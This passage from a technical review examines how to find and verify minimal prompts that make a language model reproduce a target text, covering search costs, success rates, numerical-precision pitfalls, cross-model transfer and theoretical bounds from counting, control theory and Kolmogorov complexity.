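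Schwarzschild and colleagues report running times that fit this pattern. On a single NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, the search takes a few minutes for a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters if the text is highly compressible. The worst cases, which need very long prompts, take around ten hours. Larger models take similar times on four of these cards. Memory limits the size of model that a tester can study, because the card has to hold both the model and the calculations for a batch of candidate prompts.

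*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a more recent search time for a long prompt, from a comparison of ways to recover a prompt from the training data it had generated. GCG searched for a string of the same length as the real prompt, about 30 to 33 tokens, and took 4.0 hours on the equivalent of one A100 data-centre GPU. That time covers a single length, which was known in advance, whereas MiniPrompt would have to try several. It also doesn't measure how long compressing a quotation would take, because the string had to account for a set of examples rather than one fixed text.

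Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the compute their measure needs as reasonably low. That is fair for a dispute over a few passages, but a survey of 100 incompressible sentences, at ten hours each, would keep one GPU busy for six weeks. They say they lacked the resources to run the method on an entire training set. The completion test takes only about 50 forward passes per text, because it generates a single continuation of perhaps 50 tokens. A measure that uses soft prompts also takes less compute than a search over tokens.

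Testers who only want to know whether a text is compressible can use fewer steps by setting MiniPrompt's maximum prompt length. With a maximum of 26 for the "power of light" passage, the search would stop after failing at 25 tokens, using 1,488 steps instead of 5,020. Testers would then learn only that the search found no prompt shorter than the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues also wanted to average the ratios over sets of texts, so they needed a length for the incompressible ones too.

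### How success falls with length

The most useful figures on length come from the main test of SODA, the search through mixtures of tokens, in which Skapars and colleagues tried to recover exact prompts from a model's scores at one output position. They used 1,000 random prompts for each length from one to ten, with up to 100,000 steps per search. The table gives the percentage of prompts that SODA recovered:

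| Model | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (85M) | 50,257 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

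The search almost always succeeds for very short prompts, but its success rate drops steeply as prompts grow by a few tokens. The rate still falls far more slowly than the number of possible prompts grows. For TinyStories-33M, going from six tokens to ten multiplies the number of possible prompts by about $6 \times 10^{18}$, while the success rate falls by a factor of seven. SODA always found two-token prompts within 1,000 steps, whereas testing prompts one by one would cover only 0.004% of the possibilities in 100,000 tries.

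Part of the drop comes from the limit on steps. Skapars and colleagues found that searches for longer prompts may run for thousands of steps before they make progress, and that better results on long prompts take proportionally more computing. Restarts also help. Running SODA from 100 different starting points in parallel recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, though natural text is easier to recover than the random tokens in the table.

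They conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. The two GPT-2 models support this, since their results are almost the same although one is nearly 18 times larger. The evidence on vocabulary is weaker, because both models with the larger vocabulary belong to the Qwen family, which also differs from the others in its training and design. Within that family, the larger model was clearly harder at four or more tokens. Larger models also take longer per step. A search of 100,000 steps took about 25 minutes on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

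These results are for SODA. GCG recovered 11.8% of the prompts overall on TinyStories-33M, but it probably did even worse on the longer ones. One-token prompts made up a tenth of the set, so if GCG recovered all of those, it recovered only 2% of the rest.

If $B$ is 512, MiniPrompt uses at most 102,400 forward passes at a length of five tokens and about 147,000 at fifteen, far fewer than the roughly 490,000 of those GCG searches. From these numbers alone, one would expect most of its runs to fail.

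### Any working prompt will do

The comparison is too pessimistic, because MiniPrompt can use any prompt that produces the quotation. If 500 ten-token prompts produce it, MiniPrompt needs to find only one of them.

The test in which SODA had 1,000 steps to recover prompts of one to three tokens from text alone helps to separate recovering the original from finding any working prompt. Skapars and colleagues ran it with outputs of different lengths. Dividing the recovery rate by the share of accepted prompts that were original gives a rough estimate of how often SODA found any working prompt:

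| Output tokens given | Original prompt recovered | Share of accepted prompts that were not the original | Any working prompt found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 39% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 78.6% | 27% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 48.8% | 18% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% | 17% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 17% |

The first estimate is the least certain because it is based on very few recovered prompts. But the two success rates clearly move in opposite directions as the output gets longer. The original prompt becomes easier to identify because fewer other prompts produce the same output, while a working prompt becomes harder to find because it has to make the model produce more tokens correctly.

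With 25 output tokens, about the length of a quotation, most of the prompts that SODA accepted were the originals. So for prompts of three tokens or fewer, recovering the original is nearly the same task as finding any prompt that works. The tasks probably differ more for prompts of ten or thirteen tokens, because vastly more prompts of that length could happen to work. The near-zero recovery rates at ten tokens therefore can't be used to estimate how often MiniPrompt fails.

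Bhargava and colleagues also accepted any prompt that worked, but they tried to control only the one token that follows a passage. For passages from Wikipedia, they took the 75 next tokens to which each model gave the highest probability and searched for prompts that would make each of them the most probable. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they succeeded more than 85% of the time on every model. The high rate shows how much easier the search is when the output is one token and any prompt counts. In the remaining cases, either no prompt that short exists or the search missed it.

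### How much a failed run shows

Skapars and colleagues suggest using past success rates to interpret failed searches. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. They argue that if it runs that long without finding a prompt, we can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produces the output.

The share of failed searches that missed an existing prompt depends on how likely such a prompt was to exist. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a prompt of a given length exists, and the search finds 90% of those that do. Out of 100 searches, 72 succeed, 8 miss a prompt that exists, and 20 fail because there is none. So 8 of the 28 failures, or 29%, are misses. The share falls to 9% if the chance that a prompt exists is 50%.

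This matters for MiniPrompt because its last failure usually comes just after a success. If a 13-token prompt works, a 12-token one may well exist too, so a single failure at 12 leaves more doubt than a failure far from any successful length. Extra runs are therefore most worthwhile at lengths just below the shortest working prompt found.

Testers could measure MiniPrompt's own miss rate by having the model generate texts from random prompts of, for example, twelve tokens. They would then run GCG on those texts with MiniPrompt's budget and count how often it finds any twelve-token prompt that works. Every failure would be a miss, because the original prompt works. The texts would have to be as long as the quotations under study, since the estimates from SODA suggest that working prompts are harder to find for longer outputs. Even then, the miss rate might differ for famous lines, because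 finding prompts for them may be easier or harder than for text generated from random tokens.

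## How reliably does the prompt produce the target?

The length that MiniPrompt reports is a valid upper bound only if the prompt makes the model generate the target, and often it doesn't. When Cooper and colleagues ran the code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released, 11 of 16 searches ended with a prompt that the code marked as successful but that failed to generate the target.

### Two tests that should agree

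By definition, a prompt works if greedy decoding from it produces the target. The released code uses a slightly different test. It gives the model the prompt and the whole target together (teacher forcing) and checks whether each target token is the most probable one at its position. The search stops as soon as every target token passes.

In exact arithmetic, the greedy decoding and teacher forcing tests always give the same result. If the target's first token ranks first, greedy decoding picks it, so the second step starts from the same text that teacher forcing supplies. The same reasoning applies to each later token. Teacher forcing is a sensible shortcut because GCG already runs the model on the prompt and target together to compute the loss.

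Teacher forcing and generation can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because computers round their results. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Teacher forcing processes the whole sequence in one pass. Generation normally processes one new token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones (the key-value cache), so its calculations can round differently.

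The difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, and near-ties are likely because the search stops at the first match. Until the last swap, at least one of the target's tokens still scored lower than some other token. The search ends as soon as every target token scores highest, however small the lead. Cooper and colleagues found that the resulting prompts often produced very small leads.

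Cooper and colleagues' 16 runs covered eight targets on each of two models, Llama 2 13B and its chat version. The released code generates and logs text from each successful prompt but never compares it with the target, so a failure doesn't affect the reported ratio. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the published results contain this error, because they don't know what the underlying outputs were. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be about 41% to 89%.

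A false success can make a text look more compressible than it is, because MiniPrompt then tries an even shorter prompt. In the earlier example of a 23-token target, suppose the 14-token prompt works but the 13-token one only appears to. The ratio should then be 23/14, or 1.64, instead of 1.77. If the 15- and 14-token prompts are also false successes, the search has found no working prompt.

Checking for this would take very little compute. Generating 23 tokens takes 23 forward passes, while a single GCG step with 512 candidates takes 512. The code could generate text after every apparent success and resume the search if the text was wrong.

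### How small a lead is too small?

Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. One token's lead over another in logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let $z$ be the logits from one calculation and $\hat z$ those from another that rounds differently. If token $a$ leads token $b$ in the first calculation, $b$ overtakes it in the second exactly when

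$$(\hat z_b - z_b) - (\hat z_a - z_a) > z_a - z_b$$

The left side is how much $b$ gains on $a$, and the right side is $a$'s original lead. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, $a$ stays ahead of $b$ whenever its original lead is more than $2\delta$.

Du, Khan and colleagues measured these changes in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) by running the same models and prompts in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, a typical logit changed by about 0.026, so the gap between two tokens' logits would typically change by about 0.037. Tokens with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.385 are about that far apart. A token with a probability of 0.9 leads every other token by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, about 60 times as much.

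Under greedy decoding, the two formats gave different outputs for 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the outputs diverged. The outputs could run to 256 tokens, far longer than most quotations, but 14 of the 59 diverged within the first eleven tokens. When Du and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for both runs, all the outputs agreed. These were ordinary prompts, and a prompt from a search that stops at the first match is probably more fragile.

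In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without the key-value cache on the same hardware, using Llama 2 7B and two other models. This comparison is closer to the problem with the released code. In one experiment with 600 examples per model, they report that about 1% of tokens changed in FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Elsewhere they report that all 31,500 pairs of FP16 outputs diverged, most at the first token, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% rate. The size of the effect in FP16 is therefore uncertain, but the 32-bit result agrees with that of Du and colleagues.

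### What a probability threshold guarantees

Cooper and colleagues dealt with the false successes by changing the stopping rule. They kept teacher forcing but accepted a prompt when the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 0.9, rather than requiring the target's token to rank first at every position. They used this rule to search for prompts that would produce two quotations, one from before the model's training cutoff and one from after it.

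The geometric mean is the value that, repeated at every position, would give the same total probability. It equals $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so the rule is the same as requiring

$$L(y \mid x) \le -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$$

GCG already minimises this quantity. The rule makes it continue past the first match until the whole target is fairly probable, which usually widens the thin margins too.

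The threshold is the same for every target length, but the total probability it guarantees falls as the target gets longer. This probability is at least $0.9^{17}$, or 0.17, for a 17-token target and at least $0.9^{23}$, or 0.09, for a 23-token target. Cooper and colleagues describe such a prompt as one that would reproduce the target "with high probability under sampling". That is true compared with the tiny probability of most 23-token texts, but a prompt that only just met the threshold would produce a 23-token target about once in eleven samples on average.

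Nor does the rule guarantee that greedy decoding works. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most one half, so a 17-token target that meets the threshold can contain up to two such tokens, and a 23-token target up to three. One is enough to make greedy decoding fail. Some invented prompts for a 17-token target show how the two tests can disagree:

| Probabilities of the target's tokens | Whole target | Target ranks first everywhere | Meets the 0.9 threshold |
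|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.97 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| All 0.9 | 0.17 | yes | yes |
| Sixteen at 0.99, one at 0.25 behind a rival at 0.6 | 0.21 | no | yes |
| All 0.45, each with a rival at 0.44 | 0.000001 | yes | no |

The last prompt would pass the released code's test, but a small rounding difference at any of its 17 positions could make it fail. The third prompt is numerically stable but reliably produces the wrong text under greedy decoding.

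To guarantee success under greedy decoding, a threshold on the geometric mean of the token probabilities has to rise with the target's length. The whole target must have a probability above one half, which requires a mean above 0.960 for 17 tokens and 0.970 for 23. A threshold of 0.9 is high enough only for targets of six tokens or fewer. Stricter thresholds would reject some prompts that work, so checking the generated text is still the most direct test of the original definition.

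### Using the prompt somewhere else

A prompt that works in the tester's program can still fail when someone else types it in. The search works with token IDs, but the prompt is usually published as text, which a tokeniser may split differently. For example, if the search finds the tokens "not" and "able" next to each other, they print as "notable", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. The model then receives a different, shorter prompt.

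The usual GCG implementation converts each candidate prompt to text and back, and discards those whose tokens change, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). If every candidate changes, it discards none, so a prompt that can't be typed may still get through. The pseudocode that Schwarzschild and colleagues give for GCG doesn't include this filter. Their definition allows any sequence of tokens, so it doesn't require the filter either.

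The target can have the same problem, because a model may write the right sentence using different tokens from the ones the tester expected. A token-by-token comparison would count this as a failure. In another experiment, Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat 50-token passages and avoided this problem by comparing characters. They generated 55 tokens, converted them to text, cut the text to the length of the original and required an exact match.

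Chat models add a template around the user's message, often with instructions from the developer, and the prompt may work only with the template used in the search. For example, the ending "Iron imper" stopped working on Llama-2-7B-chat once Schwarzschild and colleagues added an instruction to abstain from famous quotes. A new search found another short ending that worked. The successful replies began with "Sure! Here's a famous quote:", so a tester has to specify where the target starts.

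Sampling makes success a matter of chance. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each token of a 17-token target has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has the remaining 0.1, the model produces the whole target 17% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, each target token's probability rises to about 0.958 and the success rate rises to 49%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces this target every time.

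### Does the prompt work on another model?

Published success rates for moving optimised prompts between models depend heavily on how success is defined. *Prompts have evil twins* reports a test of 100 prompts optimised on the chat model Vicuna to have the same effect as ordinary requests. GPT-4 judged whether each model's replies answered the original requests. On other models, between 36 (Claude 3 Haiku) and 75 (Gemini Pro) of the prompts received the top rating, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B itself. The prompts therefore worked about as well on some other models as on Vicuna.

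Many differently worded replies can answer the same request. Some of the optimised prompts also retain revealing words from the original. For instance, the replacement for "Describe the star formation process" still contains "of stars", which lets another model guess the topic.

The figure is much lower when the output must be identical. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) describes a small test of 100 three-token prompts that each made GPT-2 produce a particular two-token output. On GPT-3, only 4% of them produced the same output, although 50% produced the same first token. Both models are old, but the result suggests that a prompt for an arbitrary 20-token text would rarely work on another model.

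Prompts for famous quotations might transfer better, because a second model that has memorised the line could finish it after a good start. The prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" points so clearly to Hamlet that other models might well respond to it. A prompt made of unrelated fragments probably relies more on the peculiarities of one model. Consistent with this, *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a finding by Rakotonirina and colleagues that the machine-made prompts which transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. Model size also mattered within the Pythia family, where prompts optimised on larger models kept most of their effect on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was worse.

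If the prompt fails on a second model, that isn't evidence against the original result, because the ACR is measured for one model at a time. Even if the prompt works on the second model, the ratio may change, because token counts depend on the model's vocabulary.

### What to publish with a minimal prompt

Other people can check a claimed minimal prompt if its finder publishes:

- the token numbers of the prompt and the target, the exact model version, and any template or instructions around the prompt
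- the text that the model generated under greedy decoding, with a statement of whether it had to stop at the end of the target
- the number format, hardware, batch size and cache setting, and whether the prompt also works in 32-bit arithmetic
- the probability of the whole target and the target's smallest lead over a rival at any position
- whether the prompt's tokens stay the same after conversion to text and back
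- the number of searches at the reported length and at the next shorter one, each from different random tokens, with the step limit for each. Schwarzschild and colleagues give no error bars because they averaged over sets of texts and didn't run repeated randomised trials.

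## How short can a prompt be in principle?

A search can show only that the shortest prompt is no longer than the one it found. A counting argument gives a lower bound: there are far fewer short prompts than long texts, so for any model, most texts have no prompt shorter than themselves.

### Almost no token sequence is compressible

Take a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and targets of exactly $L$ tokens. The number of prompts with fewer than $L$ tokens, including the empty one, is

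$$1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^{L-1} = \frac{V^L - 1}{V - 1} < \frac{V^L}{V - 1}$$

Under greedy decoding, a prompt always leads to the same output, so it can produce at most one target of length $L$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ such targets but fewer than $V^L/(V - 1)$ prompts shorter than $L$ tokens. Fewer than 1 in $V - 1$ of the targets can therefore have a prompt shorter than the target itself. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is fewer than 1 in 31,999.

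The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, its training data or the search method. A better model can change which sequences are compressible, but it can't raise their share above this limit. A chat template makes no difference either, because the same fixed text surrounds every prompt.

Each further token saved divides the share by another 32,000. Hamlet's line is twelve tokens long and has a four-token prompt, and at most about 1 in $10^{36}$ twelve-token sequences can have a prompt that short. The limit is also useful for checking software. Random token strings, which Schwarzschild and colleagues included in their experiments, should almost never be compressible, so a program that reports many short prompts for them is accepting prompts that don't work.

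The limit is slightly looser if testers accept any prompt that makes the target probable enough, as Cooper and colleagues did. One prompt can then count for several targets, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So if every accepted 17-token target has a probability of at least $0.9^{17}$, or 0.167, a prompt can count for at most five. The compressible share is still below 1 in 6,400.

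Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a related result for prompts judged by their loss. ("Hard" prompts consist of tokens, unlike soft prompts.) For every transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and every limit on the loss, each sufficiently large target length has at least one target that no prompt up to half as long can bring below the limit. The count above is less general about loss, but it shows that nearly all targets are out of reach, while this result guarantees only one.

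### Why ordinary sentences are different

Nearly all the sequences in that count are gibberish, so singling out an ordinary sentence takes much less information than singling out an arbitrary sequence.

The unit of information here is the bit, which is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A token chosen freely from 32,000 carries $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits. A token that the model expects with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 4 bits at one sixteenth. Adding these up gives the cost of the whole text:

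$$\text{bits}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log_2 q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss in bits, summed over the target instead of averaged. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can store the text in approximately this many bits if the reader has the same model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 23-token sentence contains 4 bits of information per token, or 92 bits in total. Six freely chosen prompt tokens carry about 90 bits and seven about 105, so a seven-token prompt has room for all the information in the sentence. The compression ratio would then be 23/7, or about 3.3.

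The measured number of bits per word varies widely with how predictable the words are. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports the number of bits that short descriptions take under a language model. "Months" takes 23.2 bits and "months of the year" takes 26.4, so the three extra words add about 1.1 bits each. A sequence of five strings such as "hcr3" and "yam5" takes 100.6 bits, or about 20 per string. These short phrases and puzzle items give a sense of the range but not an average for prose. They also suggest that the start of a text can take many more bits than its continuation. The illustrative sentence would still take 92 bits if its first token took 15 and each of the other 22 took 3.5.

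The counting argument works for ordinary sentences too, with a smaller number of targets. Imagine a collection of $2^{92}$ equally likely 23-token sentences, which is about $5 \times 10^{27}$. The table gives the largest share of them that could have a prompt of a given length, next to the share for all 23-token sequences:

| Longest prompt allowed | Number of prompts | Largest share of all sequences | Largest share of the 92-bit sentences |
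|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-86}$ | 1 in 4.7 billion |
| 5 tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-82}$ | 1 in 148,000 |
| 6 tokens | $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-77}$ | 22% |
| 7 tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{-73}$ | no limit |
| 22 tokens | $1.3 \times 10^{99}$ | 1 in 31,999 | no limit |

There are about 7,000 seven-token prompts for every sentence in the collection, but that doesn't guarantee that each sentence has one. The model would have to map different prompts to different sentences, with few prompts producing gibberish or duplicate outputs, and ordinary training doesn't set up such a mapping. The count therefore shows only that most of these sentences need at least seven tokens. Their shortest prompts may be much longer.

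Counting also doesn't limit how short the prompt for one particular sentence can be. If a model had memorised a million quotations, choosing one would take only 20 bits. There are about a billion two-token prompts, so each quotation could have its own, however long the quotation was. Even a sentence the model has never seen could in principle have a compression ratio above 1, which is why Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised only if the model compresses it more than it does typical text.

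### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Bhargava and colleagues study the limits of prompting with control theory, the study of how far inputs can steer a system. In their setup, the model's input is a prompt followed by a text, $x_0$, that the person writing the prompt can't change. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that the model gives under greedy decoding for some prompt of at most $k$ tokens. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the person types the output.

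With no fixed text, a target of $L$ tokens is compressible if it belongs to $R^{L-1}$. The counting limit applies to the reachable set for any fixed text, so no model can produce more than a small fraction of the $L$-token sequences from prompts shorter than $L$ tokens.

Because nobody can test every possible output, Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. Given a data set of fixed texts paired with desired outputs, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if

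$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\right] \le \epsilon$$

for a pair drawn at random. In other words, prompts of up to $k$ tokens fail for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pairs.

Their success rates with Wikipedia passages, given earlier, set upper bounds on $\epsilon$. With $k = 10$, the rate for the actual next token was at least 97% on all three models tested (Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B), so $\epsilon$ is at most 0.03. For the 75 most likely next tokens, the rate was at least 85%, so $\epsilon$ is at most 0.15.

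The success rate was much lower for single next tokens drawn evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely. On Falcon-7B, prompts of up to ten tokens produced only 46.43% of these. Among the tokens they did produce, the prompt length needed was almost unrelated to the token's initial probability.

Counting can't explain these failures. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts for only 65,536 possible outputs. The search may have missed some working prompts. *When control meets large language models* (2026) makes the general point that prompts found by search give a lower bound on the reachable set, while an upper bound has to come from theory.

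All these rates are for producing a single next token. To produce a 23-token quotation, a single prompt has to make the model output all 23 tokens correctly. The Wikipedia passage also came between the prompt and the output, which made the true next token much easier to produce. Using ten prompt tokens to produce one output token isn't compression, since the ratio is 0.1. Bhargava and colleagues leave outputs of several tokens to future work.

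Cheng and colleagues extend the theory to whole dialogues. Because prompts made of tokens can reach only a countable set of outputs, they introduce a coarse-grained form of reachability that doesn't require producing one exact output. This form doesn't help with quotations, which have to match exactly.

### What attention allows

Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper bound for self-attention, the part of the network where each position in the text takes in information from other positions. It does this by averaging their vectors, with weights that depend on how well the positions match.

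The output at position $i$ is the sum of a contribution from the prompt and a contribution from the fixed text. If the fixed text's contribution points partly away from the desired output, the prompt has to cancel the unwanted part. Let $r_i$ be the length of this unwanted part when there is no prompt. Then no prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output if, at any position,

$$r_i > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\mathrm{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}$$

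The three $\sigma$ values are the largest singular values of the layer's weight matrices, and each is the most its matrix can stretch a vector. $M_u$ is the length of the longest vector in the prompt, $M_x$ is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text, and $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares positions. The product $\sigma_v M_u$ limits what one prompt token can contribute, and the factor $e^{\alpha}/g_i$ limits the token's weight relative to the fixed text, whose total weight before rescaling is $g_i$.

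If the unwanted part has length 6 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, canceling it takes at least twelve prompt tokens, and twelve may not be enough. The theorem applies to the vectors that one layer produces, not the words the whole network outputs, and the exponential in $\gamma_i$ can make the bound too loose to exclude much.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for a complete transformer, a prompt's effect on the average loss per token approaches zero as the target gets longer, provided the prompt grows more slowly than the target. An example is a prompt of 10 tokens for a target of 100 and 100 tokens for a target of 10,000. The loss is computed by teacher forcing, so the model predicts later tokens from a long stretch of the target as well as the prompt, and the prompt has less influence on each prediction.

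Very long texts can therefore have very high compression ratios only if the model already predicts them well from their own earlier words. This is true of a memorised speech, for example, because the model can continue it from the first few lines. The proof shows that the limit applies beyond some length, but this length depends on the model and could be enormous, so the limit doesn't restrict prompts for quotations of 20 or 30 tokens.

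### Prompts as programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but almost certainly no short program prints a given sequence of a million random letters, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length. There are also far fewer short prompts.

A text's complexity depends on the programming language. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that an object's complexity is trivially small in a language with a built-in command for it. For general-purpose languages, the invariance theorem limits this dependence. One can write an interpreter for language B in language A and put it in front of any program written in B. The complexity of a text in A is therefore at most its complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every text.

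*Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) applies the idea to language models, treating the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. It defines the prompting complexity of a text as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a fixed instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) produce the text under deterministic decoding.

Cosma illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who use the same model for their emails. Alice writes a few rough notes, has the model expand them into a polished message and sends that. Bob replies the same way. Given the model they share, the notes contain the useful information, and prompting complexity measures how short such notes can be.

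There is no invariance theorem for prompts, because a prompt can't generally install one model inside another the way a program can contain an interpreter. The same text may have a short prompt on one model and a long one, or none, on another. A model that has memorised a speech is like a programming language with a built-in command for printing it. Prompting complexity, like the adversarial compression ratio, is therefore always specific to one model and its settings.

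### The price of readable prompts

Unlike the minimal prompt, Cosma's prompting complexity allows only plausible, human-readable prompts, so that the measure stays close to what people do when they write prompts. If both measures count tokens, prompting complexity can't be smaller than the length of the minimal prompt, because the minimal prompt can be any sequence of tokens, including a readable one.

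If readable prompts also carry about 4 bits per token, seven tokens of readable text carry only 28 bits, compared with 105 for seven freely chosen tokens. A readable prompt would then need 23 tokens to carry the 92 bits of the illustrative sentence, the same length as the sentence itself. This rough calculation suggests that a typical new sentence has no readable prompt much shorter than itself, and it helps explain why the shortest prompts found by search look like gibberish. Famous texts are an exception, since a title or a speaker's name can be enough to identify one.

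Cosma also defines several looser measures. Soft prompting complexity accepts any output within a chosen distance of the target. "Soft" refers to the approximate match, and the prompts still consist of tokens. Behavioural prompting complexity accepts any output that satisfies a specification, such as a program that passes its tests. Prompting distance compares two texts through their shortest prompts.

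Exact wording can account for most of a text's information. In *Priced Guidance* (2026), encoding a summary of a research paper word for word under the model GLM 5.3 takes a median of 1,147.1 bits. Getting the model to produce the same idea in any words takes a median of 59.9 or 102.4 bits, depending on the judge's standard for a match. At 15 bits per token, the exact summary would take about 77 prompt tokens, and the idea alone would take four to seven.

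### What can be computed

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. A short program that is still running might eventually print the text, and no general method can tell whether it will.

Language models don't have this problem. Because the context window is finite, there are finitely many prompts and every run ends. One could try the prompts from shortest to longest and stop at the first that works, which is why Cosma describes prompting complexity as computable by enumeration. In practice, showing that no prompt shorter than a 23-token target produces it would take about $10^{99}$ runs.

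A cleverer method might avoid most of those runs for particular models, but probably not for all of them. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt within a given length exists is NP-complete, even for a single target under greedy decoding. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but a method that quickly settled every case would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their main proof turns logic puzzles into specially built transformers, so that finding the prompt amounts to solving the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is when the model is Llama 2 and the target is a famous quotation.

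When prompts work to varying degrees, even an exhaustive search can have trouble reliably identifying the best one. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports this difficulty for models that predict sequences of zeros and ones. An exact target text is simpler in this respect because, rounding errors aside, each prompt either produces the text or doesn't.

### Measuring a prompt in bits

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) changes what counts as the program to get a measure that is easy to compute. When a model samples its output, random numbers determine each next token. Pass treats those numbers as the program and counts how many of their bits one has to fix to force a particular text.

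Suppose a model starts with "The" or "To", each with probability 1/2, and follows "To" with "be" a quarter of the time. The numbers from 0 to 0.5 can stand for "The", and those from 0.5 to 1 for "To". The first quarter of the range for "To", from 0.5 to 0.625, then stands for "To be", and sampling with any random number in it makes the model write those words. In binary, these are exactly the numbers that begin 0.100, so three bits are enough. The probability of "To be" is 1/8, and $-\log_2(1/8)$ is also 3.

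A text with probability $P$ gets a range of width $P$. Pass proves that the shortest program for it takes at least $-\log_2 P$ bits and less than $-\log_2 P + 2$. The full definition also includes the token that ends the text. A single teacher-forced pass over the text gives all the next-token probabilities needed to calculate $-\log_2 P$.

The value of a prompt $x$ for a text $y$ is then the number of bits it saves:

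$$\mathrm{Val}(x; y) = \log_2 \frac{q(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability of the text without the prompt. If a prompt raises the probability of the 92-bit sentence from $2^{-92}$ to one half, its value is 91 bits. The value can also be negative, because a misleading prompt makes the text less likely.

A prompt can be worth far more bits than it contains, because the model supplies the rest of the information. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most about 60 bits, but Pass points out that a single well-chosen token can be worth hundreds of bits if the text it triggers is long. He compares this to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message.

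For the same reason, the number of bits needed to encode a text with the model doesn't determine the length of its shortest prompt. The 92-bit sentence always has a sampling program of fewer than 94 bits, because the sampling procedure is an efficient decoder by design. But it may have no seven-token prompt, because the model hasn't learned to treat arbitrary tokens as a code for sentences. Conversely, a memorised line may need many bits, because a text can begin in countless ways and the line's probability without a prompt is tiny, yet two or three tokens can be enough to make the model produce it.

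Pass goes on to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A short prompt might lead such a model to work out a text, such as a list of the first hundred primes, without having stored it. Pass therefore adds a charge for the reasoning, following a version of Kolmogorov complexity by Leonid Levin that counts running time as well as program length:

$$\min_t \left\{ -\log_2 P(y \mid x, \text{first } t \text{ reasoning tokens}) + \log_2 \kappa(t) \right\}$$

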